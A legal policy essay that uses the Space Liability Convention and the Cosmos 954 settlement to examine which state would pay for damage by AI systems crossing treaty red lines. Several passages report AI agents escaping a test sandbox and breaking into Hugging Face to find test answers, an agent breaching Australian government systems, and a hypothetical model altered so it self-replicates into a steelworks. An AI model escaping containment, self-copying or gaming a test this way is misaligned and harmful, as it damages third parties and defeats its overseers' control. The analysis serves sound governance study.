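Some lawyers read the outcome as proof that the Convention works. In *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*, a McGill University commentary, the space lawyer Arnold Agaba calls the case one of the most compelling illustrations of how international law can keep order in space, especially given its Cold War setting. The timing supports him, because during the year of the negotiations Canada boycotted the Moscow Olympics over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the Soviet government had little reason to do Canada a favour.

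Pietkiewicz (2023), in *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers the Convention a reliable basis for settling such disputes, but thinks the 1981 agreement showed that nobody had ever used it. On this view, the two governments struck a diplomatic bargain for a discounted sum instead of applying the rule that victims be compensated in full.

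Pietkiewicz is right that the Protocol cannot serve as a ruling on the Convention, but he goes too far in treating the case as one where the Convention was not used. Canada based its claim mainly on Article II and met the Convention's deadline. Negotiation was also the first step under the Convention. However, the parties did not write down that the payment was owed under the Convention.

The size of the payment is ambiguous too. The 1989 note in the *Canadian Yearbook* calls it "an oversimplification" to treat the settlement as evidence that compensation under the Convention is inadequate. The negotiators also considered earlier lump-sum settlements, whether it was worth prolonging the talks, and political matters. Legal doubts probably lowered the payment as well. If each side thought Canada had roughly an even chance of persuading a commission that clean-up costs counted as damage, paying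 half the claim would have been a sensible compromise, even if both sides took the rule of absolute liability entirely seriously.

Chernobyl offers a rough comparison. The Soviet Union paid Canada for the satellite's damage under a treaty it had joined, but it paid no other country for the Chernobyl accident, which was covered by treaties it had not joined. This suggests the Convention mattered. But claims for Chernobyl would have been far larger and would have come from many countries at once, which gave the Soviet government a much stronger reason to refuse, whatever the law required. The Cosmos 954 settlement is decent evidence that a hostile government will pay a small sum under a rule of absolute liability, but it doesn't show whether the same government would pay a large one.

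The claim also doesn't show how a state would respond if a private company caused the damage, because Cosmos 954 was a military satellite that the Soviet state had built, launched and operated itself. The negotiators had no licence to examine, no insurer to call on and no company from which the Soviet government might recover the C$3 million it paid. Nobody could argue that the Soviet Union was paying for someone else's mistake. The United States could make that argument about SpaceX, and the home state of an AI developer would make it too.

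### The UN's answer on clean-up costs

On December 14, 1992, 11 years after the settlement, the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power sources in outer space that gave an answer of sorts to the question Canada and Haanappel had disputed. Under Principle 9(3), a launching State that owes compensation must also repay the injured country's documented costs of finding the debris, removing it and cleaning up, including the cost of help from third parties. On that basis, Canada could have claimed for the American assistance, at least if the United States had billed it.

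Pedrazzi thinks that the principle removed the doubt left by Cosmos 954, and that its importance for interpreting the Convention "cannot be overstated". It would probably settle another case like Cosmos 954. But the principle is formally non-binding, because the General Assembly cannot amend a treaty, and it deals with satellites that carry nuclear material, which almost nothing that falls from orbit today contains. A country clearing ordinary metal and plastic from a beach could cite the principle by analogy, but the launching State could reply that governments made the rule specifically for the danger of nuclear material.

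Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by listing search and clean-up costs in the definition of damage. They would still have to decide whether to cover only incremental costs or the full cost of the operation, a difference of almost C$8 million in Canada's case.

### Falling debris since 1981

In July 1979, while Canada's claim was pending, the American space station Skylab was about to fall to Earth. NASA's general counsel announced that there was "no question that the United States will pay damages", and that claimants would only need to show that Skylab had caused the damage. The station came down over the Indian Ocean and the Australian desert. Nobody reported any harm, and Australia made no claim.

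Much more debris falls now. The US Space Force issued alerts for nearly 820 objects entering the atmosphere in 2025, up from 110 a decade earlier, according to The Star's *Falling space junk* (2026). Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+'s *頭上から落ちてくる巨大な「宇宙ごみ」 激化する開発競争が招く野放しの危機* (2026), a Japanese version of a New York Times report, cites a Polish space official's estimate that about one object weighing over a tonne falls each week. In January 2026 the upper stage of a rocket launched by LandSpace, a private Chinese company, passed over Europe out of control, weighing around 11 tonnes. British officials asked mobile phone operators to test the emergency alert system, but the stage fell into the ocean.

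Governments have nevertheless made no second claim. In 2008 Pedrazzi knew of only one claim, as did Agaba in 2025. In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *Who Takes Out the Trash in Space?* also described Cosmos 954 as the only successful use of the Convention. Nothing reported by early December 2026 changes that. The recent incidents suggest several reasons for this.

Some injured countries cannot use the Convention, or cannot use it quickly. In May 2023, debris damaged property in western Uganda. Ugandan agencies concluded 18 months later that the debris most likely belonged to SpaceX. The United States is a party to the Convention, but Uganda is not. Agaba explains that Uganda would therefore have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty, general international law or American courts, and that it might have to prove fault under general international law.

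Kenya is a party to the Liability Convention. On December 30, 2024, a metal ring 2.5 metres across and weighing 500 kilograms landed in the village of Mukuku. Rumours soon spread online that Kenya had demanded compensation from India, as The Watchers (2025) reported, but the Kenya Space Agency had not yet identified the owner. Officials needed months to trace the ring to a French rocket that had carried an American broadcasting satellite, according to Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+. The ring had been in orbit for more than 16 years. Villagers say the impact cracked their homes, and Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Quoted in New York Times Article on Space Debris* (2026) describes them as having no clear path to compensation. They cannot bring a claim under the convention themselves, however strict France's liability is.

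In other cases the damage was too small to be worth a dispute. Part of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket fell on Poland in February 2025. It damaged some electrical equipment and a concrete block but hurt nobody, according to Universe Today's *When Space Junk Comes Home*, which notes that compensation would require a Polish claim against the United States. The consequences were domestic. Officials argued over who had received a warning, and some warnings turned out to have gone to the wrong email address. The Polish government then dismissed the head of its space agency, officially for "irregularities" in his work, according to Parsonson (2026) in *WTF is going on with the Polish Space Agency?*

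Even Canada has not made a second claim. In February 2024, metal fragments landed on a farm in Saskatchewan, one of the provinces that Cosmos 954 had contaminated. Scientific American's *A New, Deadly Era of Space Junk Is Dawning* calls the incident a near miss for the farmer. The fragments apparently belonged to SpaceX, which had earlier said that its satellites burned up completely on reentry.

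Schwartz and Berlin suggested in 1982 that two countries which expose each other to equal risks might as well bear their own losses, since litigation costs money and the claims would roughly cancel out. That could explain some restraint among the space powers, but it doesn't apply to Uganda or Kenya, which have no rockets and so don't expose other countries to the same risk.

Companies sometimes deal with the consequences before a government has to ask. When a SpaceX Starship broke up on March 6, 2025, burning debris streamed over the Bahamas. The Government of The Bahamas (2025) said it had no regulatory authority over Starship flights. SpaceX was to send teams to recover the debris and clean up while Bahamian agencies observed, according to Jamaica Observer's *Bahamian Government says debris from rocket fell in its airspace* (2025). This is cheaper and faster than three years of diplomacy.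 Outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX did it because the United States would otherwise have been liable, or because it lands other rockets in Bahamian waters and wanted to stay on good terms.

In January 2025, a Starship exploded and dropped pieces on the beaches and roads of the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, damaging a car. That May, a British minister wrote to the US State Department, focusing on the next launch. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, he asked it to consider a different site or flight path, or at least a safer time of day, and to provide more information about safety measures. ProPublica reports no request for money. The FAA had just raised its annual limit on Starship launches from five to 25. It approved the next flight the same week, on condition that an investigation was completed, and enlarged the zone that aircraft had to avoid.

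Mexico has come closest to making a second claim. *Mexico Spars with Musk Over Starship Debris* (Stillman, 2025) reported that President Claudia Sheinbaum opened an inquiry after a Starship exploded on the ground at SpaceX's site in southern Texas on June 18, 2025, and threw pieces across the border. Launch debris had already begun washing up in May on Playa Bagdad, a Mexican beach where turtles nest. In January 2026, Mexico's foreign ministry told The Washington Post that the United States was liable under the Outer Space Treaty, according to *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (YAC News, 2026).

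Mexico has not followed this up with a claim. On November 26, 2026, Sheinbaum asked the American government for talks about flights through Mexican airspace and, if necessary, about moving the launch site, from which SpaceX has applied to launch up to 456 times a year. She left the debris to Mexico's environmental prosecutor, who will decide whether SpaceX itself is liable. Mexico is therefore pursuing SpaceX over the damage while taking up the danger from the flights with the American government, which is almost the reverse of what the Convention provides for.

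A Convention claim would now face obstacles. The one-year limit may already have expired for the earliest debris. The explosion of June 2025 happened during preparations for an engine test, and a ground test may not count as an attempted launch. Local fishermen and a conservation group blame the launches for lost fish, failed turtle nests and dead dolphins, but The Washington Post found that nobody had shown that the launches caused the decline in fish. Mexico's own study of the debris, finished in July 2025, remains unpublished. If Mexico claimed and could prove the damage, the United States would have to decide for the first time whether to pay another country for an accident that a private space company had caused.

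## Which state would answer for an AI system

Mexico knows which government to approach about falling Starship debris, because the rockets take off from Texas. A launch happens once, at a known time and place, where people can see it. The company needs a licence, and a launching State registers the satellite. AI has no single event like this. A company may train a model for months in a closed data centre, copy it to servers in a dozen countries and sell access to customers who build their own agents on it. If the company publishes the weights, strangers can alter the model and run it. A treaty that copied the space rule would have to specify which of these events makes a state liable.

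### Looking for a launch

The Liability Convention covers a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. Each role has a rough counterpart in AI.

The closest equivalent to the launching state is the home state of the company that first uses the AI system. If that state became liable only at public release, it would not answer for a system that escaped while its developer was still testing it. An earlier date could be modeled on the EU's AI Act, which applies to "deployers" in the Union, meaning people or organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a developer could qualify as a deployer when its own staff use a system inside the company. A treaty could similarly make the home state liable from the system's first run.

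"Procures" is harder to apply to AI because its meaning is unsettled even for space launches. According to the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), the United States proposed during the drafting of the Liability Convention to cover a state that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took this to mean sharing in the decision to launch and in a substantial part of the project. Manufacturing the space object or giving technical help was not enough. On Japan's reading, a government that commissioned a model and helped plan its training would be liable, but a government whose companies only supplied the chips would not. Some space lawyers would also count a state whose nationals finance a launch. Large AI companies have investors in many countries, so that reading could make dozens of governments liable for one model.

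For an AI system, the territory is the country where the servers are located. The facility matters separately when one state runs a site inside another, as Russia does at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. The AI equivalent is a data centre that an operator from one country runs in another.

The comparison fails after the launch because another country can become involved with an AI model whenever someone copies, modifies or runs it. Countries become launching States through their part in a single event, so the list is complete once the rocket has left the ground.

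### The dispute over AI in space

Space lawyers face a smaller version of this problem because satellite operators use AI for tasks such as collision avoidance. The space lawyer Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that the software developer's state answers for such AI under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. He reasons that work done on Earth counts as an activity in outer space if its primary and intended purpose lies there, and that writing AI specifically for spacecraft meets this test. The activity is "national" to the developer's state because only that state can authorize and supervise the developer, as Article VI requires. Wedenig and Nelson (2024) add in the same publication that the developer's state is generally in the best position to control how the AI is built.

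The International Institute of Space Law's report considers a communications satellite with an operator in one state, an AI developer in a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. Its working group disagreed about which state would be responsible. One member thought the developer's state could be responsible. Others chose the state that deploys and actually controls the satellite, and would not hold a state responsible merely for providing the servers. The report also describes the view that developing AI is not a space activity, because navigation software is a component like a camera or a solar panel.

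The comparison with a solar panel is reasonable for software that a satellite maker buys, tests and installs. It is less convincing if the developer keeps updating the AI from the ground, since the operator then depends on decisions made in the developer's country.

Wedenig's argument covers only AI built for space. A general-purpose model that a satellite operator adopted would probably fail his first test, and many of the systems that might cross a red line are general-purpose models. His point about supervision applies to any AI system, though, because a developer's government can inspect the developer and other governments usually cannot. Even if Wedenig is right, Article VI deals with breaches of the treaty, so it would not make the developer's state pay for an accident in which nobody broke a rule.

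Whether a state owes compensation without a breach depends on whether it counts as a launching State. Li (2025) observes in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that the definition covers a state that procures the launch of a whole space object, but not one responsible only for its AI component. A launching State must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault, but for damage in orbit the claimant has to prove fault. Li worries that victims could go without a remedy because launching States might argue that the AI acted independently and that they had breached no duty. This worry is justified only for damage in orbit. Wedenig (2025), in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, likewise warns that a state using AI might escape liability altogether for damage in outer space.

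Li would extend the definition to states that procure or control a space object's AI, and to private companies. Once governments had agreed on certification standards, he would also limit absolute liability for AI-driven objects to cases where nobody had properly certified the AI for use in space. If the AI had been properly certified, victims on the ground would have to show a breach of a standard of care. Li thinks they could now manage this because more information about space technology is public. But public information about rockets and AI products seldom includes the internal logs that would explain why a particular system failed.

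Wedenig prefers to rely on existing international law because new treaties are so hard to agree on. He argues that the general rules on state responsibility, state liability and treaties are enough to deal with AI in space, but he doesn't think the launching-State rules are enough by themselves. His chapter *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty* (2025) finds that those rules are not always entirely suitable for AI. It also suggests that highly advanced AI could amount to a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a ground for suspending or ending a treaty.

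The outcome of this debate matters little to someone hurt by a falling satellite. According to the International Institute of Space Law's report, victims can normally find at least one launching State, most easily the one that registered the satellite, and claim full compensation from it. A victim of an AI accident on Earth has no launching State to claim from. If the treaty names the wrong state, or one that has not joined, the victim may receive nothing.

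### Four possible rules

A treaty could hold liable the state that hosted the servers on which a developer trained the model. Large training runs need large data centres, which are difficult to hide, and the host government can cut off their electricity. But a host may have provided only land and power, and may know nothing about the model. Liability would also stay with the host whatever happened after training, even if a later modification made the model dangerous. A company could avoid the rule by training in a country that had not joined the treaty, or in one too poor to pay. If a company trained one model in several countries at once, several states would be liable.

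A rule based on the developer's home state would make the government with the most power over design, testing and release liable. Moving a company's managers and engineers is harder than renting servers elsewhere. A company could still register in a country with weak rules without moving its staff, so the treaty would have to define the home state by where people run the company and build the system. Some companies would have more than one home state under that definition. Wedenig notes the same difficulty for space software when engineers in different countries work on one program. The rule would also miss systems with no established developer, such as a model built jointly by volunteers in many countries.

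Liability could instead fall on the state that hosts the data centre where the system was running when it caused the damage. That state can have the machines switched off, which may be the fastest way to stop the harm. But this is probably the worst of the four rules. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. A company could move its work to another country's servers whenever a government became too strict. And if a system escaped onto a hospital's servers and attacked a bank abroad from there, the hospital's country would have to pay for the bank's losses.

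The remaining candidate is the deployer's state, where the person or business using the system is located. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, the EU's AI Act already applies to a deployer located in the EU even if the system's provider is elsewhere. Making the deployer's state answer for the system works well when a user deliberately directs an AI agent to attack someone, because the user's government can arrest the user. It works badly when the user did nothing unusual and a design flaw caused the crossing, because the user's government had no influence over the design. Companies could also deploy their riskiest systems through a subsidiary in a country with few inspectors.

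The deployer rule also fails if the user and the victim are in the same country. If a business in Kenya runs an American company's agent, and the agent damages a Kenyan hospital, Kenya is the liable state and has no foreign government to claim from. Such accidents could be common, because people often use AI agents to deal with nearby customers and suppliers.

### A $100 million accident in five countries

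Suppose a company in state A trains a model on rented servers in state B and publishes the weights. A programmer in state C modifies the model so that it no longer refuses to copy itself. A user in state D runs the modified version as an agent on her own computers. Without any human approval, the agent copies itself into the control system of a steelworks in state E and wrecks equipment worth $100 million. All five states have joined a treaty under which a state must pay for such a red-line crossing without proof of fault.

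| Rule | Who owes compensation to E |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability of every state involved | A, B, C and D are each liable for the full $100 million, but E collects it only once |
| State of training | B owes $100 million |
| Home state of the original developer | A owes $100 million |
| Home state of whoever last modified the model | C owes $100 million |
| State of the data centre running the system | D owes $100 million, or a sixth state does if the user rented servers abroad |
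| State of the deployer | D owes $100 million |

Under joint and several liability, E would probably claim from whichever state was easiest to identify and most able to pay. If that were A, it would pay $100 million and then seek contributions from the others. The Liability Convention has no rule for dividing the compensation among participants in a joint launch who have not agreed on their shares. If the four states divided it equally, as the Convention requires for orbital collisions when nobody can establish the degree of fault, each would bear $25 million. If D then refused to pay, A would bear D's share as well as its own, or $50 million in total.

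States that launch a rocket together can agree beforehand how to divide liability, because they know one another and have chosen to cooperate. But the company in A may never have heard of the programmer in C or the user in D. A would in effect guarantee the debts of every country where someone might use the model. It could refuse to join a treaty on those terms or forbid its companies to publish their weights.

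Dividing the cost by fault would be fairer to B, which only hosted the servers. C and D might pay most of it because people there removed the safeguard and ran the resulting system. But the four governments would then have to argue about fault among themselves, and they would need much of the same evidence that E does not have to find under absolute liability. E would not have to wait for them to agree before being paid.

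The number of liable states also affects who can claim, because under the space rule a launching State's own nationals get nothing. Li points out that with more launching States, the victim's own state is more likely to be one of them, and could then use the exclusion to avoid paying. The steelworks could have faced this problem if the user had lived in E. An AI treaty could deal with it by reducing E's claim only by E's own share of the cost. If the cost were split equally, E could still collect $75 million from the others.

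### When the weights are public

The case would be simpler if A's company had kept the weights to itself and sold access over the internet. The company could then have refused the modification, cut off the user and given E its logs, and A could have ordered it to do so. Once the company has published the weights, neither it nor A can recall them, repair them or count the copies.

Publication is the event in an AI system's life that most resembles a launch. An identifiable company does it on a particular day and cannot undo it, and a government could require a licence for it. If a treaty followed space law strictly, A would remain liable for every copy for as long as anyone ran one. A launching State also carries a permanent risk, but for one object that cannot multiply and usually has a single operator.

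Permanent liability would give state A a good reason to test models without their safeguards before publication, since someone is likely to remove them. It would also make A pay for harm caused by abilities that other people added years later. A could ban publication altogether, even of small, fairly harmless models, because a ban would be cheaper than assessing each model.

Shifting all liability to C as soon as someone there modifies the model would let A escape liability too easily. A company in A could ask an affiliate in another country to make a trivial change and republish the model, and A would no longer be liable. C may also have contributed little to the danger. If the programmer spent an afternoon removing a refusal, and A's company spent months training the model to break into computer networks, A had much more opportunity to prevent the accident.

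A better rule might make A and C jointly liable to E, but let A recover its payment from C if A proves that the modification gave the system the ability to cross the red line. E would not have to investigate this, because A's company still has the original model and can test whether it could copy itself with its refusals removed. The rule would be hard to apply if the programmer in C merged several published models from different countries, because the dangerous ability may not have existed in any one of them. A time limit on A's liability, like the five years in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would make the risk easier to insure but leave later victims with claims only against C and D.

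None of these rules helps much if A is outside the treaty. People in every member state could still download the model, and E could claim only from the countries where someone trained, modified or ran it.

### Proving which system did it

E can use these rules only if it can find out where the system came from. In space, a second treaty helps with this. The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which opened for signature in 1975, requires a launching State to record each object it sends into orbit or beyond in a national register. If several states launched an object, they choose one to register it. That state must give the UN the names of the launching States, the date and place of launch, and the object's orbit and general function. Anyone may consult the UN's register. If a state still cannot identify an object that caused damage, other parties to the treaty,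 especially those with tracking equipment, must help as far as they feasibly can.

The register is incomplete. *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a page from UNOOSA, the UN office that keeps the register, says that states have registered about 85% of all satellites and other spacecraft. An earlier UNOOSA publication counted 15,550 registered satellites out of almost 17,000, or about 91%, so registration may be falling behind. The treaty sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable".

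A register of large AI training runs could record the developer, its home state, the location of the servers, the date and the amount of computing power. The states involved could agree at registration which of them would pay first, much as joint launchers choose a state of registry. Developers could also file a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. If investigators in E recovered an exact copy of the model, they could match it to the register within minutes. But a standard fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single number in the weights, so the programmer in C would have prevented a match without meaning to. Investigators might still recognize the model from its behaviour, though this would be weaker evidence. And if the agent had attacked the steelworks from a distance, E might have only a record of network traffic and no copy to examine.

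In that situation, the duty to help with tracking may be more useful than the register. An AI treaty could require states with large cloud companies or strong cyber agencies to preserve and share the relevant logs when another member reports damage.

Arbel and colleagues show why even good logs may not be enough. In an example set in 2030, a man asks an AI agent to improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates some of the work to a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody will admit to running the agent named in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who makes or uses AI agents might be sued, and so has some reason to keep the agents hard to trace. They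 also say that starting another copy of an agent is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through a new kind of company, called an A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each of its legal acts, such as signing a contract, would carry a digital certificate that leads back to the owners. For a treaty on state liability, the certificate's main use would be to show which state the deployer was in. It would work best for ordinary business, because a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that had no certificate. It would help less with an agent breaking into a steelworks, which doesn't need the steelworks to accept its certificate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect companies to adopt the system voluntarily, so they suggest that governments require it for access to markets and computing power. That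 requirement would cover agents on commercial cloud servers, but not one on the user's own computers in D.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations by states, separates three questions: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. The code and servers may show where a system came from, but proving who deployed it requires a record of the authorization. E could therefore prove that the agent came from A's model without ever finding the user in D.

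The choice of rule thus determines what E has to prove. The deployer rule requires E to find one user, who may be hiding, among perhaps millions. Under the home-state rule, E only has to show where the model came from, and few companies can train the most capable ones. This is a strong practical reason for making the home state pay first. A can force its own company to hand over customer records, so it could then look for the user and claim the money back from D. If the company has published the weights, however, it has no record of who is running them.

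## Whether a duty to pay for damage can enforce a prohibition

The Liability Convention makes a lawful activity more expensive. A launching State that pays for a crashed rocket has usually done nothing forbidden and may keep launching. A red line bans an activity whatever its benefits, but a state that only has to pay for the damage may treat the payment as the price of breaking the ban. If a crossing costs a government $60 million and its AI industry brings in billions, the government can afford to let crossings continue.

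The objection is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, liability, fines and criminal penalties may deal with some harms, but they "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". If AI systems permanently escaped human control, there might be no court left to hear a claim and no government able to pay it. Developers and home states would know in advance that they would never have to pay for this outcome, so the duty to pay could not make them more careful to avoid it.

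### Proof of safety before release

Supporters of prevention would make a developer prove, before deploying a system, that it will not cross a red line. They compare this with nuclear power, where an operator must show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before starting a plant. The required level of safety depends on what the public needs, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that meets it.

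A developer can prove compliance only with a rule precise enough to test. A ban on self-replication is fairly easy to test because copying is an identifiable act. A ban on "power-seeking" is harder to test. A system that asks for more computing power to finish an ordinary job is seeking resources, but few people would forbid that. Regulators would have to describe what is clearly allowed and what is clearly forbidden, then use case studies to narrow the range of unclear cases.

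The explainer also concedes that developers "probably" cannot give this proof for many systems based on large language models. The models' inner workings are too opaque, and a full analysis would probably show that the systems do cross the lines. Strict enforcement would therefore keep many of today's models off the market until developers found designs they could verify. Supporters accept this, arguing that people should not have to run a substantial risk of extinction because developers don't fully understand their own technology.

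In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil doubts that any regulator could write rules that ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. He wants developers to pay for all the harm they cause, because they know their own systems best and would then have a reason to use that knowledge, even where the industry's best practices fall short. But he acknowledges that nobody could sue over human extinction.

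Timing is another difficulty for those who favor prevention. In July 2026, an OpenAI prototype that the company never meant to release helped break into another company's systems during a test. A rule that required proof of safety only before public release would have come too late. Developers need such tests to find out whether a model is safe, so a preventive treaty would also have to regulate how they contain models during testing.

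### An international agency for AI

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the nuclear bargain, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for access to civilian technology, while the nuclear powers kept their military advantage for the time being. Chesterman suggests a similar exchange between the countries that lead in AI and those that mainly want its benefits.

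The agency's main red line would forbid the weaponization of AI. In the narrow sense, this means lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but Chesterman also includes any system that poses a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable. States would have to prevent anyone from deploying a system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. This rule would also help victims find a home state to claim from.

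The agency could set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate emergency responses. Chesterman would also copy the IAEA's structure, in which a board of some member states meets five times a year to oversee the IAEA's work. This has made the IAEA more effective than it would have been under an annual assembly of all members. A severe AI emergency might also justify action by the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or use force.

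Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Chesterman also sees political obstacles. The United States and China are both wary of outside control, and he does not expect a state to warn others promptly about an uncontrollable system if the state might avoid being identified as the source. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster. Absolute liability could make states more reluctant, because a state that gave the warning would be identifying itself as the one that has to pay. A treaty could reduce the amount owed by a state that warned others at once.

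Inspection and compensation can operate side by side, as they do for nuclear plants, and Chesterman himself calls the Liability Convention "an interesting model". The case for prevention is a convincing argument against a treaty that relies on payment alone, but a much weaker one against requiring payment for repairable damage, since inspectors will sometimes miss problems.

### Which AI harms count as damage

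Under the Liability Convention, only harm to health and property counts as damage. The table applies this definition to AI systems that have crossed a red line.

| Harm | Example | Status under the Convention's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or illness | A system shuts down hospital equipment and patients die | Covered |
| Damage to physical property | A system wrecks the machinery in a steelworks | Covered |
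| Search and clean-up costs | A country checks its hospital networks for copies of an escaped system | In doubt |
| Lost data | A system erases a bank's records but leaves its computers working | In doubt |
| Mental harm | A system impersonates a kidnapped child to the child's parents | In doubt |
| Pure economic loss | A shop loses a week's sales because a payment network is down | Outside |
| Crossing without harm | Engineers delete an unauthorized copy before it does anything | Outside |

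Space lawyers still disagree about whether liability extends to damage caused without a physical impact. Any damage a program causes would be of this kind, so an AI treaty should make clear that covered harms need not have a physical cause.

If the bank loses data, it could argue that its records are themselves property. A better argument might be that a computer without the records it needs is damaged, even if the hardware works. Canada made a similar argument about its contaminated land. Neither argument works well when a system has only copied the data, because the owner still has the data and can still use the computer as before.

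Distinguishing property damage from economic loss can also mean that similar losses are oddly treated differently. If an AI agent burns out a factory's motors and production stops for a month, the factory has a claim for the motors and perhaps for the lost production. If the agent instead locks staff out of the control system for a month without breaking anything, the factory may have no claim, although it has lost nearly as much money.

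Liability triggered by damage suits some proposed red lines far better than others. Mass surveillance, social scoring and AI impersonation rarely injure anyone physically or destroy property, and governments would ban them mainly to protect people's rights and prevent fraud. A ban on helping with biological weapons does concern physical harm, but an AI system crosses that line when it helps. The damage occurs only if someone later builds and uses the weapon, and in most cases nobody would. A treaty that required payment only for physical damage would therefore impose almost no financial penalty for crossing several of the best-known red lines.

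### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI (2026) explains that in July 2026 it was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Without being told to, they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to July 9–13.

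No red-line treaty was in force. If one had banned AI systems from breaking into other people's computers without human approval, and had used the Liability Convention's rules on compensation, the United States would have been the home state because OpenAI is an American company. Proving whose system it was would have been easy, but only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it.

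Hugging Face, the main victim, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials for the company's services. It found no sign of tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists.

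Very little of this is damage in the Convention's sense. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face did not lose the data that the agents copied. One of its employees told Forlini that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they gave to its cloud systems. The stolen test answers may have made the test less useful, but that is an economic loss. Hugging Face's best claim would be for the cost of investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its machines, which raises the same doubt as the cost of Canada's search for the remains of Cosmos 954.

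Even a strong claim would fail because the Convention does not cover damage to the launching State's own nationals, however severe. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) identify the company as a Delaware corporation, and the law firm HSF Kramer describes it as based in the United States. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) places the attack there too. Foreign investment in the company would not change the result, because the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that a claim for harm to a company normally belongs to the company's own state, not to its shareholders' states.

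Hugging Face would have to rely on American law. HSF Kramer thinks civil claims over such an intrusion raise fewer conceptual problems than criminal charges. A computer crime usually requires a person who intended the unauthorized access, while a civil court can ask who designed the test, who ran the agents and what safeguards were missing.

Some of the victims may have been foreign. OpenAI found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information in the other two. In its July updates, OpenAI did not name the services or give the account owners' nationalities. If one of the owners was a German company, for example, the nationality rule would not bar a claim by Germany. But Germany would still have to show damage, and merely reading an account's contents probably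 does not damage property.

### Australia's position

In a separate incident, the victim was a foreign government. Hall reports in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into an Australian government health platform. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had opened non-public files but had exposed no personal information. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Victoria's health department.

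OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a general email address. It later apologized for the delay. Under the Convention's one-year limit, Australia could have brought a claim against the United States until September 2027.

Unlike Hugging Face, Australia would meet the nationality requirement, but its claim would probably fail for lack of damage. It had to investigate the breach and check its other systems. If the definition of damage excluded the cost of that work, the United States would owe nothing, even though an American company's system had broken into a foreign government's computers. A treaty copied from space law would have provided hardly any of the "legal consequences" that Albanese promised.

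California responded to the Hugging Face intrusion quite differently, by suing OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

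Bonta is asking for penalties and court orders, not compensation for Hugging Face, so his case depends much more on what OpenAI did and the danger it created than on what the victims lost. That approach suits a prohibition better than the Liability Convention does, but it works because a Californian court has power over a company based in California, whereas Australia has no such power over the United States.

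### Losing the defence for unlawful activities

The Liability Convention treats unlawful conduct more severely in one respect. A launching State can reduce its payment by pointing to the claimant's gross negligence or intent to do harm, but not if the launching State's own unlawful activities caused the damage. No tribunal has ever applied this exception, but it could become the normal rule in a red-line treaty, because states would owe compensation only for crossings, and the treaty would forbid every crossing.

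Suppose a foreign bank ignores repeated warnings that its systems are open to intruders. An escaped AI agent then does $100 million of damage, and a tribunal attributes 40% of it to the bank's gross negligence. The agent's home state would owe $60 million if it kept the defence and $100 million if it did not.

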